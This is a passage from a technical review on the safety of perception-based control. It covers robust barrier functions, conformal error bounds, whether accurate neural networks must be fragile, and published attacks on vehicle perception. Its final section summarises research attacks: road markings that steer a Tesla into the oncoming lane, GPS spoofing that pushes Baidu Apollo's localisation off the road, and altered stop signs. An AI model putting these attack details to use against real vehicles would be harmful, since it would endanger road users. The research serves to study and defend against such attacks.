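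For a simple case, suppose a car can drift 85 centimetres from the lane centre before it touches the line, and the controller sets its sideways speed u directly. With α(h) = κh, the ordinary condition is u ≤ κ(0.85 − x). The robust one is

u ≤ κ(0.85 − x̂ − ε).

The controller treats the line as if it were ε closer. With ε = 20 centimetres and a correct estimate, it stops the car 20 centimetres before the line. If the estimate places the car 20 centimetres too close to the line, it stops the car 40 centimetres short. The guarantee reduces the usable lane even in perfect conditions. If ε exceeds 85 centimetres, no command satisfies the conditions for both lines at once.

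In the same example, if the map places the car 30 centimetres further from the line than it really is, the error exceeds the assumed bound by 10 centimetres, and the car can cross the line by 10 centimetres. A small violation of the bound therefore has a small effect here. The effect may be more serious for an unstable vehicle, because a short delay in the correction can leave it beyond recovery.

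The method assumes that the image depends only on the state and that every state produces a distinct image. Fog, traffic and changing light break the first assumption, unless the error bound is large enough to include their effects. Sometimes no command meets the safety condition, so designers often add a slack variable, which lets the controller violate the condition at a high penalty. The controller can then always find a command, but the strict guarantee no longer applies.

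Dean, Taylor and colleagues also use the theorem to plan data collection. They calculate how much perception error each state can tolerate and collect more images where the tolerance is low. In their model of learning from noisy labels, halving the tolerable error requires at least four times as many nearby images.

Tests of the method used a simulated Segway, which balances on two wheels. In one test, the pitch reading was always too low by 0.2 (presumably radians). In another, a regression model trained on 800 labelled images estimated position and pitch from a 15-hertz camera. In both tests, the vehicle left the safe set with an ordinary barrier function and stayed inside with the robust one.

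In the camera test, the largest estimation error of the robust run was 0.201, just above the assumed bound of 0.2, so the theorem didn't strictly cover the run. The vehicle stayed safe anyway, which suggests that the margin was larger than necessary. Dean, Taylor and colleagues estimated the constants from a grid of states, so the true values could be higher. The published comparison uses only one starting point in each test.

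*Learning Certifiably Robust Controllers Using Fragile Perception* (2022) uses a robust barrier function as one part of a larger system for estimation and control. The system still needs an error bound, because the barrier function takes that bound as an input.

### Conformal error bounds

Conformal prediction bounds the map's error without a formula for the error distribution. The designer collects n calibration images that have known positions and weren't used to train the map, computes the error for each, and sorts the errors. To bound the error on a new image with probability 1 − δ, the designer uses the error at rank (n + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up. With 999 images and δ = 0.05, that is the 950th smallest error. This works for any map and any distribution, provided the new image is exchangeable with the calibration images, which in practice usually means that all the images are drawn independently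 from the same distribution.

Yang, Pappas and colleagues (2023) use conformal prediction to measure the uncertainty of a perception map and build it into the control design (*Safe Perception-Based Control under Stochastic Sensor Uncertainty using Conformal Prediction*). Unlike Dean, Taylor and colleagues, they allow for random sensor noise whose distribution the designer doesn't know.

The probability applies to a single image, but a vehicle has to be safe for a whole drive. At 30 images a second, a bound with δ = 0.05 fails 1.5 times a second on average. A simple way to be 99 per cent sure that the bound holds for a minute is to divide the permitted 1 per cent chance of failure equally among the 1,800 images. This requires δ = 0.0000056 and at least 179,999 calibration images. An hour requires almost 10.8 million.

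A smaller δ also widens the margin. If the errors were Gaussian with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, the bound would be about 20 centimetres for δ = 0.05 and 45 centimetres for the one-minute guarantee. With the 45-centimetre bound, the car in the lane example would lose more than half of its 85 centimetres on each side. Perception errors often include occasional large outliers, which would make the one-minute bound even larger.

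The probability is also an average over all states. A map that is accurate on straight roads and wrong at every bend can satisfy a 95 per cent guarantee if bends make up less than 5 per cent of the calibration images. The survey *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes how to extend a bound across states using a finite net of states, assuming that the sensor and the estimate change continuously between them. Dean and colleagues also assumed smoothness for their slope.

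When a conformal bound fails, the guarantee gives no limit on the size of the error. A half-metre error from one image may do little harm, since the next image corrects it. But failures are likely to come in groups, as with the shadow across the lane. If they all occur at the same bend, the car will be in the wrong place every time it gets there. A low failure rate alone therefore doesn't show that a drive is safe.

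### Guarantees from 2025 and 2026

*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie et al., 2025) applies conformal prediction to agents that choose among a finite set of actions. For each observation, the method produces a set of possible states that contains the true one with a chosen probability. A safety shield then restricts the available actions according to these state estimates. The paper illustrates the method with an experimental system that uses neural networks to guide aeroplanes along taxiways. Restricting the actions can reduce performance, just as widening a barrier margin can, because fewer actions remain when the perception map is less certain.

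A new controller also takes the vehicle to different states, which changes the images even in the same weather. Dean and colleagues pointed out that statistical guarantees must account for this shift. *Perceive With Confidence* (Dixit, Mei and colleagues, 2025) does so with a calibration method for pre-trained object detectors. The method remains valid when the robot visits a different mix of states, whereas ordinary conformal bounds may not.

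An error bound fits naturally into model predictive control, which repeatedly plans a short trajectory, carries out the first command and plans again. A designer can shrink the permitted region so that the vehicle stays safe even if the perception estimate is wrong by the assumed amount. Dean and colleagues note that such methods work well in practice, but that it is hard to ensure in advance that the planner will always find a feasible trajectory.

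In *VIGOR-MPC*, Trisovic, Rickenbach and colleagues (2026) take a different approach because they consider perception errors usually hard to bound reliably. These errors combine small noise with occasional large outliers and vary with the viewing angle, light and scene. Their system trains a fast "student" controller to imitate a slower "teacher" that has exact track data and always has a safe plan within its field of view. The student works from noisy, incomplete camera data and learns from examples how much to rely on it.

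In autonomous racing, the student approached the teacher's lap times, cut the computation per step by more than 90 per cent, and worked on tracks it had not seen in training. The method avoids the problem of a violated error bound by not using one, but it therefore has no formal guarantee. The teacher's guarantee doesn't carry over to the student, because imitation doesn't prove that the student will act safely on a new image. Trisovic and colleagues also assume that the vehicle knows its own state and uses the camera only for the track and obstacles.

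### An attacker who changes the image

The conformal guarantees of 2025 don't by themselves extend to such an attacker. Calibration covers an attack only if the calibration images contain it in the same form and frequency, and an attacker who studies the map can choose changes that are missing from those images. The method of Dixit and colleagues allows for a change in which states the robot visits, which is different from a change in the image of a given state. Robust versions of conformal prediction allow for some difference between the calibration data and later data, but the designer must first set a bound on that difference.

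The theorem of Dean and colleagues can cover some attacks, because its proof allows every error within the bound to take its worst possible value, whether chance or an attacker causes it. They add that many of their results extend to noise in the images if its effect on the map's output is bounded. If an attacker can shift that output by at most η, the designer can replace R₀ with R₀ + η. In the earlier example with S = 0.2 and a gain of 0.3, the guarantee holds under any attack that shifts the measured position by less than about 22 centimetres.

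Proving a value for η is difficult because clean images, however many the designer collects, don't show how far the output can move when someone alters the pixels. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023) describes the guarantees by Dean and her co-authors as covering "simple perception noises". A certified network, which has a proven limit on how much its output can change for a given change in the pixels, could supply η for small alterations. It would not help against the attack described by Khazraei and colleagues, which replaces the whole image with a genuine-looking view from another position. The map's error about the real vehicle then has no limit, even if the map is perfectly accurate about the image it receives.

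## Whether accurate neural networks must be fragile

A perception network turns thousands of pixels into a label or a position, and the theorems on linear filters don't establish how much its output must change when those pixels change slightly. The studies below vary how a network is trained, perturb every pixel by a small amount, and compare the errors with and without the perturbation. Most use networks that classify photographs, so accuracy usually means the share of test images a network labels correctly. The robot studies perturb the camera's view more crudely and measure whether the robot completes its task.

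### Test error and local slope

In the linear theorems, every measurement has its own random noise, so large weights increase the error even in nominal conditions. Genuine images contain little such noise, so a network can have a low test error and still respond strongly to changes that never occur in genuine images.

Suppose a camera has only two pixels, and in every genuine image the brightness of each equals the car's position in metres. One perception map averages the two pixels. Another multiplies the first by 10.5 and subtracts 9.5 times the second. Both maps are exact on every genuine image, so both have a test error of zero. But if an attacker changes each pixel by 0.01, the first map is wrong by at most 1 centimetre and the second by up to 20. Adding independent random noise of 0.01 to each pixel in the test images would reveal the difference, with typical errors of 0.7 and 14 centimetres.

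With real cameras, many more directions go untested. In *Revisiting PGD Attacks for Stability Analysis of Large-Scale Nonlinear Systems*, Havens, Keivan and colleagues (2022) train networks to balance a simulated pendulum using the last two camera images, which together contain 42,336 numbers. The pendulum's angles at those two moments determine both images, so genuine inputs vary in only two ways.

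The local slope of a network at an image is the largest change in its output per unit of change in the image, over all changes up to some small size. An upper bound on this slope is called a local Lipschitz constant. The slope of a deep network varies from image to image, unlike that of a linear map. If the slope is at most L, an attack that changes each pixel by up to ε can move the output by at most Lε.

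This slope differs from Dean and colleagues' S, which concerns movements of the vehicle rather than changes to the pixels. Collecting more real images helps a designer estimate S but reveals little about L.

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020), Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues estimated local slopes by searching around each test image for the steepest change. They compared ordinary training with several alternatives, including adversarial training, which searches for a harmful perturbation of each training image and then adjusts the network to answer correctly despite it. In the table, the digits are handwritten numerals and the photographs come from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes. Brightness runs from 0 to 1, and the attacker may change each value by up to 0.1 for digits and 0.031 for photographs.

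| Images and training | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack | Average slope found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, ordinary | 99.2% | 59.8% | 67 |
| Digits, adversarial | 99.3% | 97.2% | 9 |
| Photographs, ordinary | 93.8% | 0% | 426 |
| Photographs, adversarial | 83.5% | 43.5% | 26 |

The two digit networks have the same architecture and almost the same test accuracy, but their slopes differ by a factor of more than seven, so test error doesn't determine the slope. Adversarial training made the digit network robust without any loss of accuracy, but for photographs it lowered accuracy by ten percentage points. Researchers have disagreed since 2018 about whether such a loss is unavoidable.

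### A task where accuracy and robustness conflict

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) constructed a simple task in which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust. Each input has a label of +1 or −1. Its first feature equals the label 95 per cent of the time and has the opposite sign otherwise. The other d features are each normally distributed with variance 1 and a mean of η times the label, where η is small.

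With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single weak feature has the right sign only 51 per cent of the time, but the average of all 10,000 has the right sign 99.9 per cent of the time, because its standard deviation is only 0.01. An attacker who can change every feature by up to 2η = 0.06 can shift all the weak features towards the wrong label, which gives the average the wrong sign 99.9 per cent of the time. A classifier that uses only the first feature is 95 per cent accurate with or without the attack, because a change of 0.06 can't turn +1 into −1.

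A cleverer combination of the features doesn't avoid the conflict. In ordinary data, inputs where the first feature indicates one label and the weak features indicate the other come from the 5 per cent of cases where the first feature is wrong, so the classifier should follow the weak features. Under attack, the same inputs come from the 95 per cent of cases where the first feature is right, so the classifier should follow the first feature. If it follows the first feature on a fraction f of these inputs, it loses 5f percentage points of ordinary accuracy and gains 95f points under attack, or 19 points for each point lost.

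Tsipras and colleagues proved that a classifier with an ordinary error rate of δ is right at most 19δ of the time under this attack. A classifier with 99 per cent ordinary accuracy can therefore be at most 19 per cent accurate under attack, and one with 96 per cent can be at most 76 per cent accurate. More training data doesn't help, since the conflict is a property of the distribution.

The result depends on how the attacker is limited, however. The limit of 0.06 applies to each feature separately, so the attacker can change all 10,000 at once. The attack on the Kalman filter was limited by total energy. With an energy limit just above 1, the attacker could always reverse the sign of the first feature but could lower the accuracy of the average only to about 98 per cent, so the accurate classifier would also be the robust one.

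Tsipras and colleagues also trained networks on real images. With few training examples, adversarial training sometimes raised ordinary accuracy, most clearly for digits. With the complete training sets, it lowered ordinary accuracy, and training against stronger attacks lowered it further. These results match their explanation that ordinary networks rely on many weak features, but they could also have other causes.

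*Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) found a similar pattern across 18 networks trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. Smaller perturbations were enough to fool the more accurate networks. On the paper's fitted curve for perturbations limited per pixel, the size needed falls from 0.046 at 60 per cent accuracy to 0.016 at 80 per cent, and would reach zero at 86 per cent. Other networks have passed 86 per cent, where the curve would give an impossible negative size, so it describes the networks available in 2018 and can't be a general law.

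### Classes that lie far apart

Yang and colleagues replied that real image classes don't overlap the way they do in Tsipras and colleagues' example. They measured the distance between two images as the largest difference in any pixel value. In CIFAR-10, every training image is at least 0.212 from the nearest training image of another class, while the usual attack changes pixels by at most 0.031. The classes were closest together in the data set of photographed house numbers, one of four they studied. After they removed three duplicate or very noisy images out of 73,257, the smallest distance between classes there was 0.094, still more than twice the attack's maximum change.

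If images of different classes are always at least 2r apart, a classifier can be perfectly accurate and robust to changes of up to r. It computes an image's distance to the nearest possible image of each class and chooses the closest class. An unaltered image is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from every other. An attack of size r can move it at most r away from its own class and no closer than r to any other, so the right class remains at least as close as any other. The distances also change gradually with the image, so the classifier can be built from a function with a low slope.

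This proves that such a classifier exists, but building it requires knowing every possible image of each class. Separation between a finite number of images is also weaker evidence than it may seem. Two unrelated photographs almost always differ greatly in at least one pixel, so most images with different labels would be far apart even if the labels were assigned at random. A robust classifier would then exist for those images, but no classifier could learn to predict the random labels of new ones.

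Yang and colleagues accept that training still doesn't produce the accurate, robust networks that they argue can exist. They attribute the loss of accuracy to training methods that don't make the network smooth enough or don't generalise to new images. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified 99.8 per cent of training images and 83.5 per cent of test images correctly. Under attack, those figures fell to about 93 and 44 per cent. Dropout, a standard remedy for poor generalisation that switches off random parts of the network during training, raised one robust method's accuracy on images of house numbers from 91.9 to 94.1 per cent without an attack and from 54.4 to 62.4 per cent with one.

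*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) likewise attributes the problem to the difficulty of learning robust classifiers that generalise, and emphasises the amount of training data. If this explanation is right, more data and better methods should improve standard and robust accuracy together.

### Clean and robust accuracy by 2026

Both have improved since then. In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) combine adversarial training with millions of synthetic images from a diffusion model, an image generator that learns to remove noise. They also train the classifier's internal features to resemble the generator's, a step called alignment. The table shows results on CIFAR-10 with the usual limit of 0.031, using AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks.

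| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training only | 84.6% | 55.3% |
| With 1 million synthetic images | 91.1% | 63.4% |
| With 20 million | 92.4% | 67.3% |
| With 50 million | 94.4% | 71.3% |
| With 50 million and alignment | 95.1% | 72.0% |

The networks in the table differ, so more data is not the only cause of the improvement. In the clearest comparison, which uses one network and no synthetic images, alignment raised clean accuracy from 84.6 to 89.2 per cent and accuracy under attack from 55.3 to 57.7 per cent. Alignment also improved both on ImageNet, with an attack limit half as large. One network's clean accuracy rose from 74.4 to 76.3 per cent, and its accuracy under attack rose from 54.3 to 56.4 per cent.

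Researchers have improved robust networks' accuracy both with and without an attack, so earlier networks had not reached a limit where raising one meant lowering the other. But robust networks are still less accurate than ordinary ones. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 robust networks published up to 2024 with networks trained in the ordinary way. The most robust CIFAR-10 network is 93.6 per cent accurate without an attack and 75.3 per cent with one, while the best ordinary network reaches 99.5 per cent. On ImageNet, the most robust network scores 78.8 and 62.1 per cent, against 91.0 per cent for the best ordinary one.

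Part of this gap exists because the ordinary networks have better architectures. Robust networks were still less accurate when Bunzel could compare them with published results for exactly the same architecture, by an average of 7.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 8.5 on ImageNet, and 14 on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. One robust ImageNet network beat its ordinary counterpart by 0.4 points, but this is weak evidence because the ImageNet comparisons use the original training recipes, and later recipes gave better results. The comparison figures also come from different publications, so differences in training may account for some of the gaps.

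The benchmark limits how much robustness can improve. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) cites earlier work in which accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 levelled off near 90 per cent as networks and data sets grew, partly because some of the attacked images also fooled people. If a perturbation makes a cat look like a dog to people too, even a robust network has no correct answer to give. This can happen even when the original images of cats and dogs are far apart, which is another reason not to rely on separation alone.

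All these figures are for small changes to every pixel. Yang and colleagues warn that such changes are only a small part of the possible attacks, and that clean benchmarks may give a false sense of security.

### From classes to positions

An ideal classifier can give exactly the same output when a genuine image changes slightly, because the correct answer stays the same, but a network that measures position has to change its output whenever the car moves.

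Yang and colleagues consider only classification, but a similar argument works for estimating position. Suppose that any two genuine images taken d metres apart differ in brightness by at least 0.5d in some pixel. Then some function gives the exact position for every genuine image, and its output changes by at most 2 metres per unit of brightness everywhere. This function exists because a numerical function defined on part of a space can always be extended to the rest without becoming steeper. An attack that changes each pixel by at most 0.031 could shift the estimated position by at most 6.2 centimetres, so the function would be accurate and fairly robust.

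Accuracy and robustness do conflict when two distant places look almost alike. Suppose two points on a road are 5 metres apart, and their images differ by less than 0.031 in every pixel. A map that is exact on genuine images must give different readings for the two points, so the attacker can move its reading by 5 metres. A map that reports the midpoint for both images could limit the error to 2.5 metres, but it would also have that error without an attack. (A sudden jump of 5 metres would probably trigger an anomaly detector, so the conflict is less serious in a control loop than for a single image.)

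Shadows and traffic make such coincidences more likely because they give each position many possible images, some of which may be close to images from other positions.

Small errors are most harmful where a large change in position has little effect on the measurements, as with poor observability in the linear theory. But linear theory normally assumes that inputs vary in every direction, so only one set of weights is the most accurate. *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) summarises results for linear models in which adversarial training improves robustness but reduces standard accuracy. Real images, however, do not vary in most directions, so many networks with different slopes can have the same test error. A designer may be able to choose a flatter one without losing accuracy.

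### Limiting the slope

A Lipschitz-bounded network is built so that its slope never exceeds a chosen limit L. For a position map, multiplying L by the largest pixel change gives η, the furthest an attacker can move the measured position. In the earlier example, Dean and colleagues' guarantee held for shifts of up to about 22 centimetres, so with pixel changes of up to 0.031, L would have to be below about 7 metres per unit of brightness.

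For classifiers, *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* uses the same idea to prove a minimum accuracy under attack. The exact accuracy under attack is generally too hard to compute for a large network. But if the network's slope is limited, an attack can change each class's score only by a limited amount. If the highest score exceeds every other score by more than twice that amount, the attack can't change the predicted class.

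Adversarial training provides no such proof. It reduces the success of the attacks used in training and testing, but failing to find a harmful perturbation doesn't show that none exists. According to Huang and colleagues, however, provable methods often need more computation when the network is in use, or perform worse than adversarially trained networks against actual attacks.

Setting the slope limit too low also causes errors. Suppose that moving the car by d metres changes no pixel by more than 0.5d. A correct position map then needs a slope of at least 2. If the designer limits the slope to 1.8, the reading can rise by at most 0.9 metres for each metre the car moves, a scale error of at least 10 per cent. Doyle's regulator with both gains at 10 becomes unstable if the reading changes by less than 0.93 for each unit of true position, so reducing the slope to protect that loop from attacks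 on the image could make it unstable even without an attack.

### Measuring the effect on the loop

A study would have to measure the clean error, the error under attack and the behaviour of the closed loop for the same networks to tell whether a more accurate network makes a controlled machine less robust. Many studies measure only some of these. In pole-balancing experiments, for example, Xu and colleagues found that networks with the same clean error led to different control performance, but they did not test the networks under attack.

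Havens and colleagues use adversarial attack methods to test the stability of the whole control loop. They perturb the machine's starting state instead of its images, and look for the largest region around the upright position from which the controller can still recover. For a region of a given size, their program simulates a run, repeats it with a small change to each state variable, and uses the differences to move towards a worse starting state. If the controller recovers even from the worst state found, the program tries a larger region.

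For a simulated pole on a cart, the estimated region had a radius of 0.283 for a controller that used camera images and 0.181 for one that received the exact state. For a jointed double pole, the radii were 0.077 and 0.034. The two controllers were different networks trained separately, so these results do not show that cameras make a loop more stable. The estimates are also not guarantees, because the search can miss the worst starting state, and some of the estimated regions contained states from which the controller failed.

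The method works because a pendulum or a pole has only a few state variables. Finding the worst change to two camera images in the same way would take more than 42,000 simulated runs for each step of the search, and Havens and colleagues say their method isn't practical for that problem. Their results show how far the loop can recover from a bad start, but not how an attack on its images would affect it.

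*Agent-Centric Observation Adaptation for Robust Visual Control under Dynamic Perturbations* (Fang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measures how poor images affect task performance. The simulated cameras switch between seven kinds of degradation, including rain, haze, motion blur and low light. The average score of one learned controller fell from 769 with clean images to 562 with degraded ones. A second network that repaired each image and removed the background raised the average to 730.

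Removing the background, which the task didn't need, seems not to have reduced performance in good conditions, where the controller scored 769 without it and 767 with the full scene. Fang and colleagues also tested image repair on a real robot arm. Motion blur or dim light with added noise had reduced the arm's success on two tasks from 100 per cent to at most 10 per cent, and repair restored it to between 75 and 95 per cent. These tests included only random degradation, but an attacker could also target the repair network.

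### Six robot models with degraded views

*LIBERO-VPro* (2026) compares six general-purpose robot models in about 196,000 simulated attempts at manipulation tasks. OpenVLA-OFT, π₀ and π₀.₅ turn images and a written instruction directly into movements. FastWAM, LingBot-VA and LaWAM also learn to predict how the scene will change.

The benchmark has 12 categories of challenge. Five hide or corrupt what the robot sees: the object to be moved, its destination, the area around the gripper, whole images for a short time, or one of the two cameras. A sixth delays or freezes a camera. Two more create contradictions, one between the cameras and the other between the real scene and a model's own predictions. The last four change the scene with distracting objects, different starting conditions, ambiguous appearances or unusual object shapes. The category that uses a model's own predictions applies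 only to LingBot-VA, so the averages in the table cover the other 11.

| Model | Normal success | One camera missing | Delayed or frozen camera | Unusual object shapes | Average of 11 categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.0% | 29.3% | 24.0% | 81.7% | 56.4% |
| π₀ | 92.5% | 28.2% | 27.0% | 79.3% | 60.6% |
| π₀.₅ | 97.2% | 22.7% | 20.5% | 85.4% | 64.5% |
| FastWAM | 98.8% | 10.1% | 17.0% | 88.2% | 66.0% |
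| LingBot-VA | 97.0% | 21.0% | 34.5% | 86.4% | 67.3% |
| LaWAM | 98.5% | 18.0% | 16.6% | 87.8% | 65.7% |

No model is the most robust in every category, and models that perform better under normal conditions aren't always more robust. OpenVLA-OFT and LingBot-VA have the same normal success rate but differ by 11 points on average under the challenges. FastWAM has the highest normal success rate and does best with unusual shapes, but it does worst when a camera is missing.

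Across the six models, success under normal conditions has a correlation of 0.88 with success on unusual shapes and −0.70 with success when a camera is missing. Neither correlation is strong evidence about the cause, because there are only six models and they differ in many ways. Someone who looked at only one of the two tests could conclude that accuracy supports robustness or that it prevents it, depending on the test.

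A model that often succeeds when an object is hidden isn't always robust, because it may have memorised where the object usually is. When the benchmark moved the target and put another object in its usual place, FastWAM's success fell to 4.75 per cent and π₀.₅'s to 22.25 per cent. The models often reached for the wrong object, so their high scores under normal conditions depended partly on a familiar layout.

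Two of the models also controlled a real robot arm, with ten attempts for each condition. Their success rates were at most 10 per cent when the external camera's image was black, even though the wrist camera still worked. The simulated and real tests use degraded, delayed or conflicting views and changed scenes. None uses perturbations optimised to mislead a particular model, so the results don't measure adversarial robustness.

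### Evidence for a forced trade-off

A forced trade-off requires a limit that applies to every possible network, such as the one Tsipras and colleagues proved for their artificial task. To prove one for a position map, researchers would have to find pairs of genuine images that differ by less than the attack budget but come from distant positions, and show that a less accurate map has a smaller error under attack. A search through recorded drives could find such pairs. Finding none would be weaker evidence, because the recordings contain only some of the possible images.

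Experiments can't rule out a better network that nobody has trained yet, but they can provide evidence on whether the trade-off comes from training or from an unavoidable limit. The most useful experiments would give each network the same architecture, data and computing time, and vary only how strongly training favours robustness. Researchers could then repeat the comparison with more data and larger networks. If the loss of clean accuracy shrank towards zero, training would be the likely cause. If it settled at the same level across very different methods, an unavoidable limit would be more plausible.

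For a control loop, they would also have to keep the filter and controller the same, because a higher filter gain could make the loop more sensitive even if the network were no easier to fool.

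## Attacks on the perception of road vehicles

Researchers who attack a real vehicle can rarely make such controlled comparisons, because they usually cannot change its perception system. The studies below mostly vary the perturbation, which may be markings on the road, false satellite signals, an altered stop sign, or degraded camera and lidar data. They measure how often one component fails or how the whole vehicle behaves, for example whether it leaves its lane. Few of them vary accuracy, which here means performance in ordinary driving.

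Two of the studies point to opposite causes. One attributes the vulnerability to a lane detector that is too sensitive, and the other finds that a positioning filter is vulnerable when its estimates are uncertain.

### A lane detector that finds faint markings

Jing, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Too Good to Be Safe*, tested whether inconspicuous markings on the road could make a Tesla Model S with Autopilot software from 2018 detect a lane that didn't exist. The car's lane detector is a neural network that turns a camera image into a second image, where brighter pixels mean more confidence in a lane line.

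They first altered camera images digitally and scored each alteration by how strong a false lane it produced relative to how visible it was. In all five scenes, including a dim garage, an alteration that people would hardly notice produced a clear false lane. They then put markings on a road surface, and the false lane appeared in both bright and dark conditions. Finally, they let the car steer itself through a junction where the real lane lines stopped. It followed the false lane 5.1 metres to the side, into the lane for oncoming traffic, at an average of more than 40 kilometres per hour. They give no success rate for repeated drives.

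Jing and colleagues argue that a driver couldn't have reacted in time, because the car needs only 0.92 seconds to move 5.1 metres sideways and a surprised driver needs at least 1.2 seconds to react. The 0.92 seconds seems too low because it leaves out the time spent turning. It is the time a car at 40 kilometres per hour would need if it were already travelling at 30 degrees to the road. Tesla confirmed that the attack could change the car's behaviour and replied that drivers must pay full attention while the car steers itself.

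Jing and colleagues attribute the fault to the detector's sensitivity, not to a lack of ability. Their evidence is that the network reported a lane for markings that people barely notice. This shows that the detector was sensitive to faint markings. It does not show that a less sensitive detector would have been safer or less accurate, because they tested only one detector and did not vary its accuracy.

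Their explanation is plausible, because real lane lines wear away and a detector has to find the faint ones too. Suppose a detector scores every mark on the road and reports a lane line when the score exceeds a threshold. Scores average 2 for real lines and 0 for other marks, with a standard deviation of 1 for both. If nine marks in ten are real lines, the most accurate threshold is −0.1. The detector then classifies 93 per cent of all marks correctly, but it accepts 54 per cent of the marks that aren't lane lines. Raising the threshold to 1 reduces that share to 16 per cent but also lowers the accuracy to 84 per cent.

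A better detector would avoid most of this conflict. If real lines scored 4 on average, the most accurate threshold would be 1.45, and the detector would be 99 per cent accurate while accepting only 7 per cent of the other marks. An attacker would choose marks with unusually high scores, so all these shares understate how easily the detector could be fooled. Greater accuracy makes the detector easier to fool if it comes from lowering the threshold, but harder to fool if it comes from distinguishing lines from other marks more reliably. The Tesla experiments don't show which was true of the car's detector.

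The car also lacked a second source of information to check the detector against. An earlier report on Tesla's lane recognition, quoted by Sophos, found it robust in ordinary conditions but criticised the car for basing its steering only on the lanes the camera detected. A car that could recognise the oncoming lane might have ignored the false line, however sensitive its detector. Jing and colleagues suggest comparing the camera's results with radar, lidar or satellite positioning.

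### False satellite signals and an uncertain filter

Combining sensors is not a complete defence either. In *Drift with Devil*, Shen, Won and colleagues (2020) studied the localisation software of Baidu Apollo, a driving system used by robotaxis in China. The software is a Kalman filter that combines satellite positions, positions found by matching lidar scans to a map, and inertial measurements. Its published error of 5.4 centimetres was the lowest among the fusion methods in their survey of papers from three leading robotics conferences in 2018 and 2019.

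The attacker follows the car, knows where it is and controls the satellite positioning data it receives. The tests ran the real software on recorded and computer-generated sensor data, so no car left the road. An attack succeeded if it caused a large enough sideways error in the estimated position. On a local road, an error of 0.9 metres takes the car off the pavement and one of 2.4 metres takes it into the oncoming lane.

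Shen and colleagues searched for the most damaging false positions in each ten-second window. On a generated drive without sensor noise, the error never exceeded 7.6 centimetres. On a real four-minute recording, the error stayed below 0.9 metres in 76 per cent of the windows but exceeded 2 metres in 14 per cent. In the latter windows, it grew exponentially until the correct lidar positions were so far from the estimate that the filter's anomaly test rejected them. Shen and colleagues call this the take-over effect.

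They then compared windows with and without take-over on four quantities. An odds ratio of 1 would mean no association.

| Quantity | Correlation with take-over | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Filter's uncertainty at the start | 0.42 | 21.1 |
| Uncertainty reported by the lidar | 0.44 | 11.8 |
| Disagreement between lidar and filter | 0.12 | 5.9 |
| Inertial measurements | 0.01 | 2.0 |

They conclude that take-over happens in "relatively unconfident periods", when the filter gives the satellite positions more weight. Suppose the filter combines one satellite position with five lidar positions, all with a reported error of 5 centimetres. The satellite position gets 17 per cent of the weight. If the lidar's reported error rises to 15 centimetres, that share rises to 64 per cent, and the same false signal moves the estimate almost four times as far.

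The vulnerable periods therefore did occur when the other estimates were uncertain, but uncertain estimates aren't always inaccurate. In one test on the generated drive, Shen and colleagues kept the lidar positions exact and raised only the uncertainty reported for them. The false signal still moved the estimate further, because the lidar was given less weight.

Greater accuracy would probably help here. A better lidar that also reported its smaller errors would make the position estimate more accurate and reduce the weight given to the false signal. But giving precise sources more weight contributes to the problem, because an attacker can send false positions that appear precise.

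Shen and colleagues also tried two public fusion filters that were accurate only to within 1 to 2 metres after tuning. The filters in the study differed in design as well as accuracy, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of accuracy.

An attack that exploited the vulnerable periods succeeded on all six recordings. When the attacker had up to two minutes and used the best settings for each recording, at least 97 per cent of attempts would have taken the car off the road, and at least 91 per cent would have taken it into the oncoming lane. When the attacker had to choose the settings beforehand, the average success rates were 84 per cent for leaving the road and 81 per cent for entering the oncoming lane.

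*The Ghost Navigator* (2025) argues that earlier studies overlooked how the vehicle's own dynamics affect such attacks. In the 2020 analysis, inertial measurements, which record the car's motion, had almost no correlation with take-over, but that analysis used one four-minute drive, which may not have included enough different manoeuvres to reveal an effect.

### Why a missed stop sign may not mean a missed stop

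Shen and colleagues measured the error in the filter's output, which directly affects steering. Many other studies attack an object detector and count the images in which it misses an object. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) tested whether such misses make a vehicle break traffic rules.

The researchers chose the most effective published stop-sign attack for each of four detectors, plus a second attack on one of them. They filmed real altered signs as a driver would see them at the roadside, at distances from 45 to 4 metres, and measured how often each detector found the sign. They then simulated a vehicle that detected the sign at these rates. The simulation also included planning, braking and a tracker, which remembers objects between images.

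The attacks succeeded in 5 to 71 per cent of cases at the detector, yet the vehicle never passed the stop line illegally. Each attack had 30 runs, ten each at 25, 30 and 35 miles per hour. (With no violations in 30 runs, the true rate could still be almost 10 per cent.)

The table shows the results for the detector with the highest attack success.

| Distance | Normal sign detected | Altered sign detected |
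|---|---|---|
| 4–5 m | 100% | 58.2% |
| 5–10 m | 100% | 90.0% |
| 10–15 m | 71.3% | 76.2% |
| 15–20 m | 31.3% | 34.6% |
| 20–25 m | 0% | 0.1% |
| 25–45 m | 0% | 0% |

The 71 per cent success rate is the average share of missed detections over nine distance ranges. By the same calculation, the detector missed the normal sign 66 per cent of the time, mainly because it can't recognise any stop sign from far away. So the attack added only 5 percentage points to the miss rate, and between 10 and 20 metres the detector found the altered sign slightly more often than the normal one.

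The other reason is that a vehicle gets many chances to see the sign. At 30 miles per hour, the braking distance is about 15 metres. Under one attack on another detector, the detection rate was 38 per cent when the sign was 25 to 20 metres away and 90 per cent when it was 20 to 15 metres away. A car at that speed with a camera recording 30 images a second takes about 11 images over each 5-metre stretch. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing the sign in all 11 images is 0.5 per cent on the first stretch and practically zero on the second. Wang and colleagues found that the tracker was always tracking the sign before the car came within braking distance.

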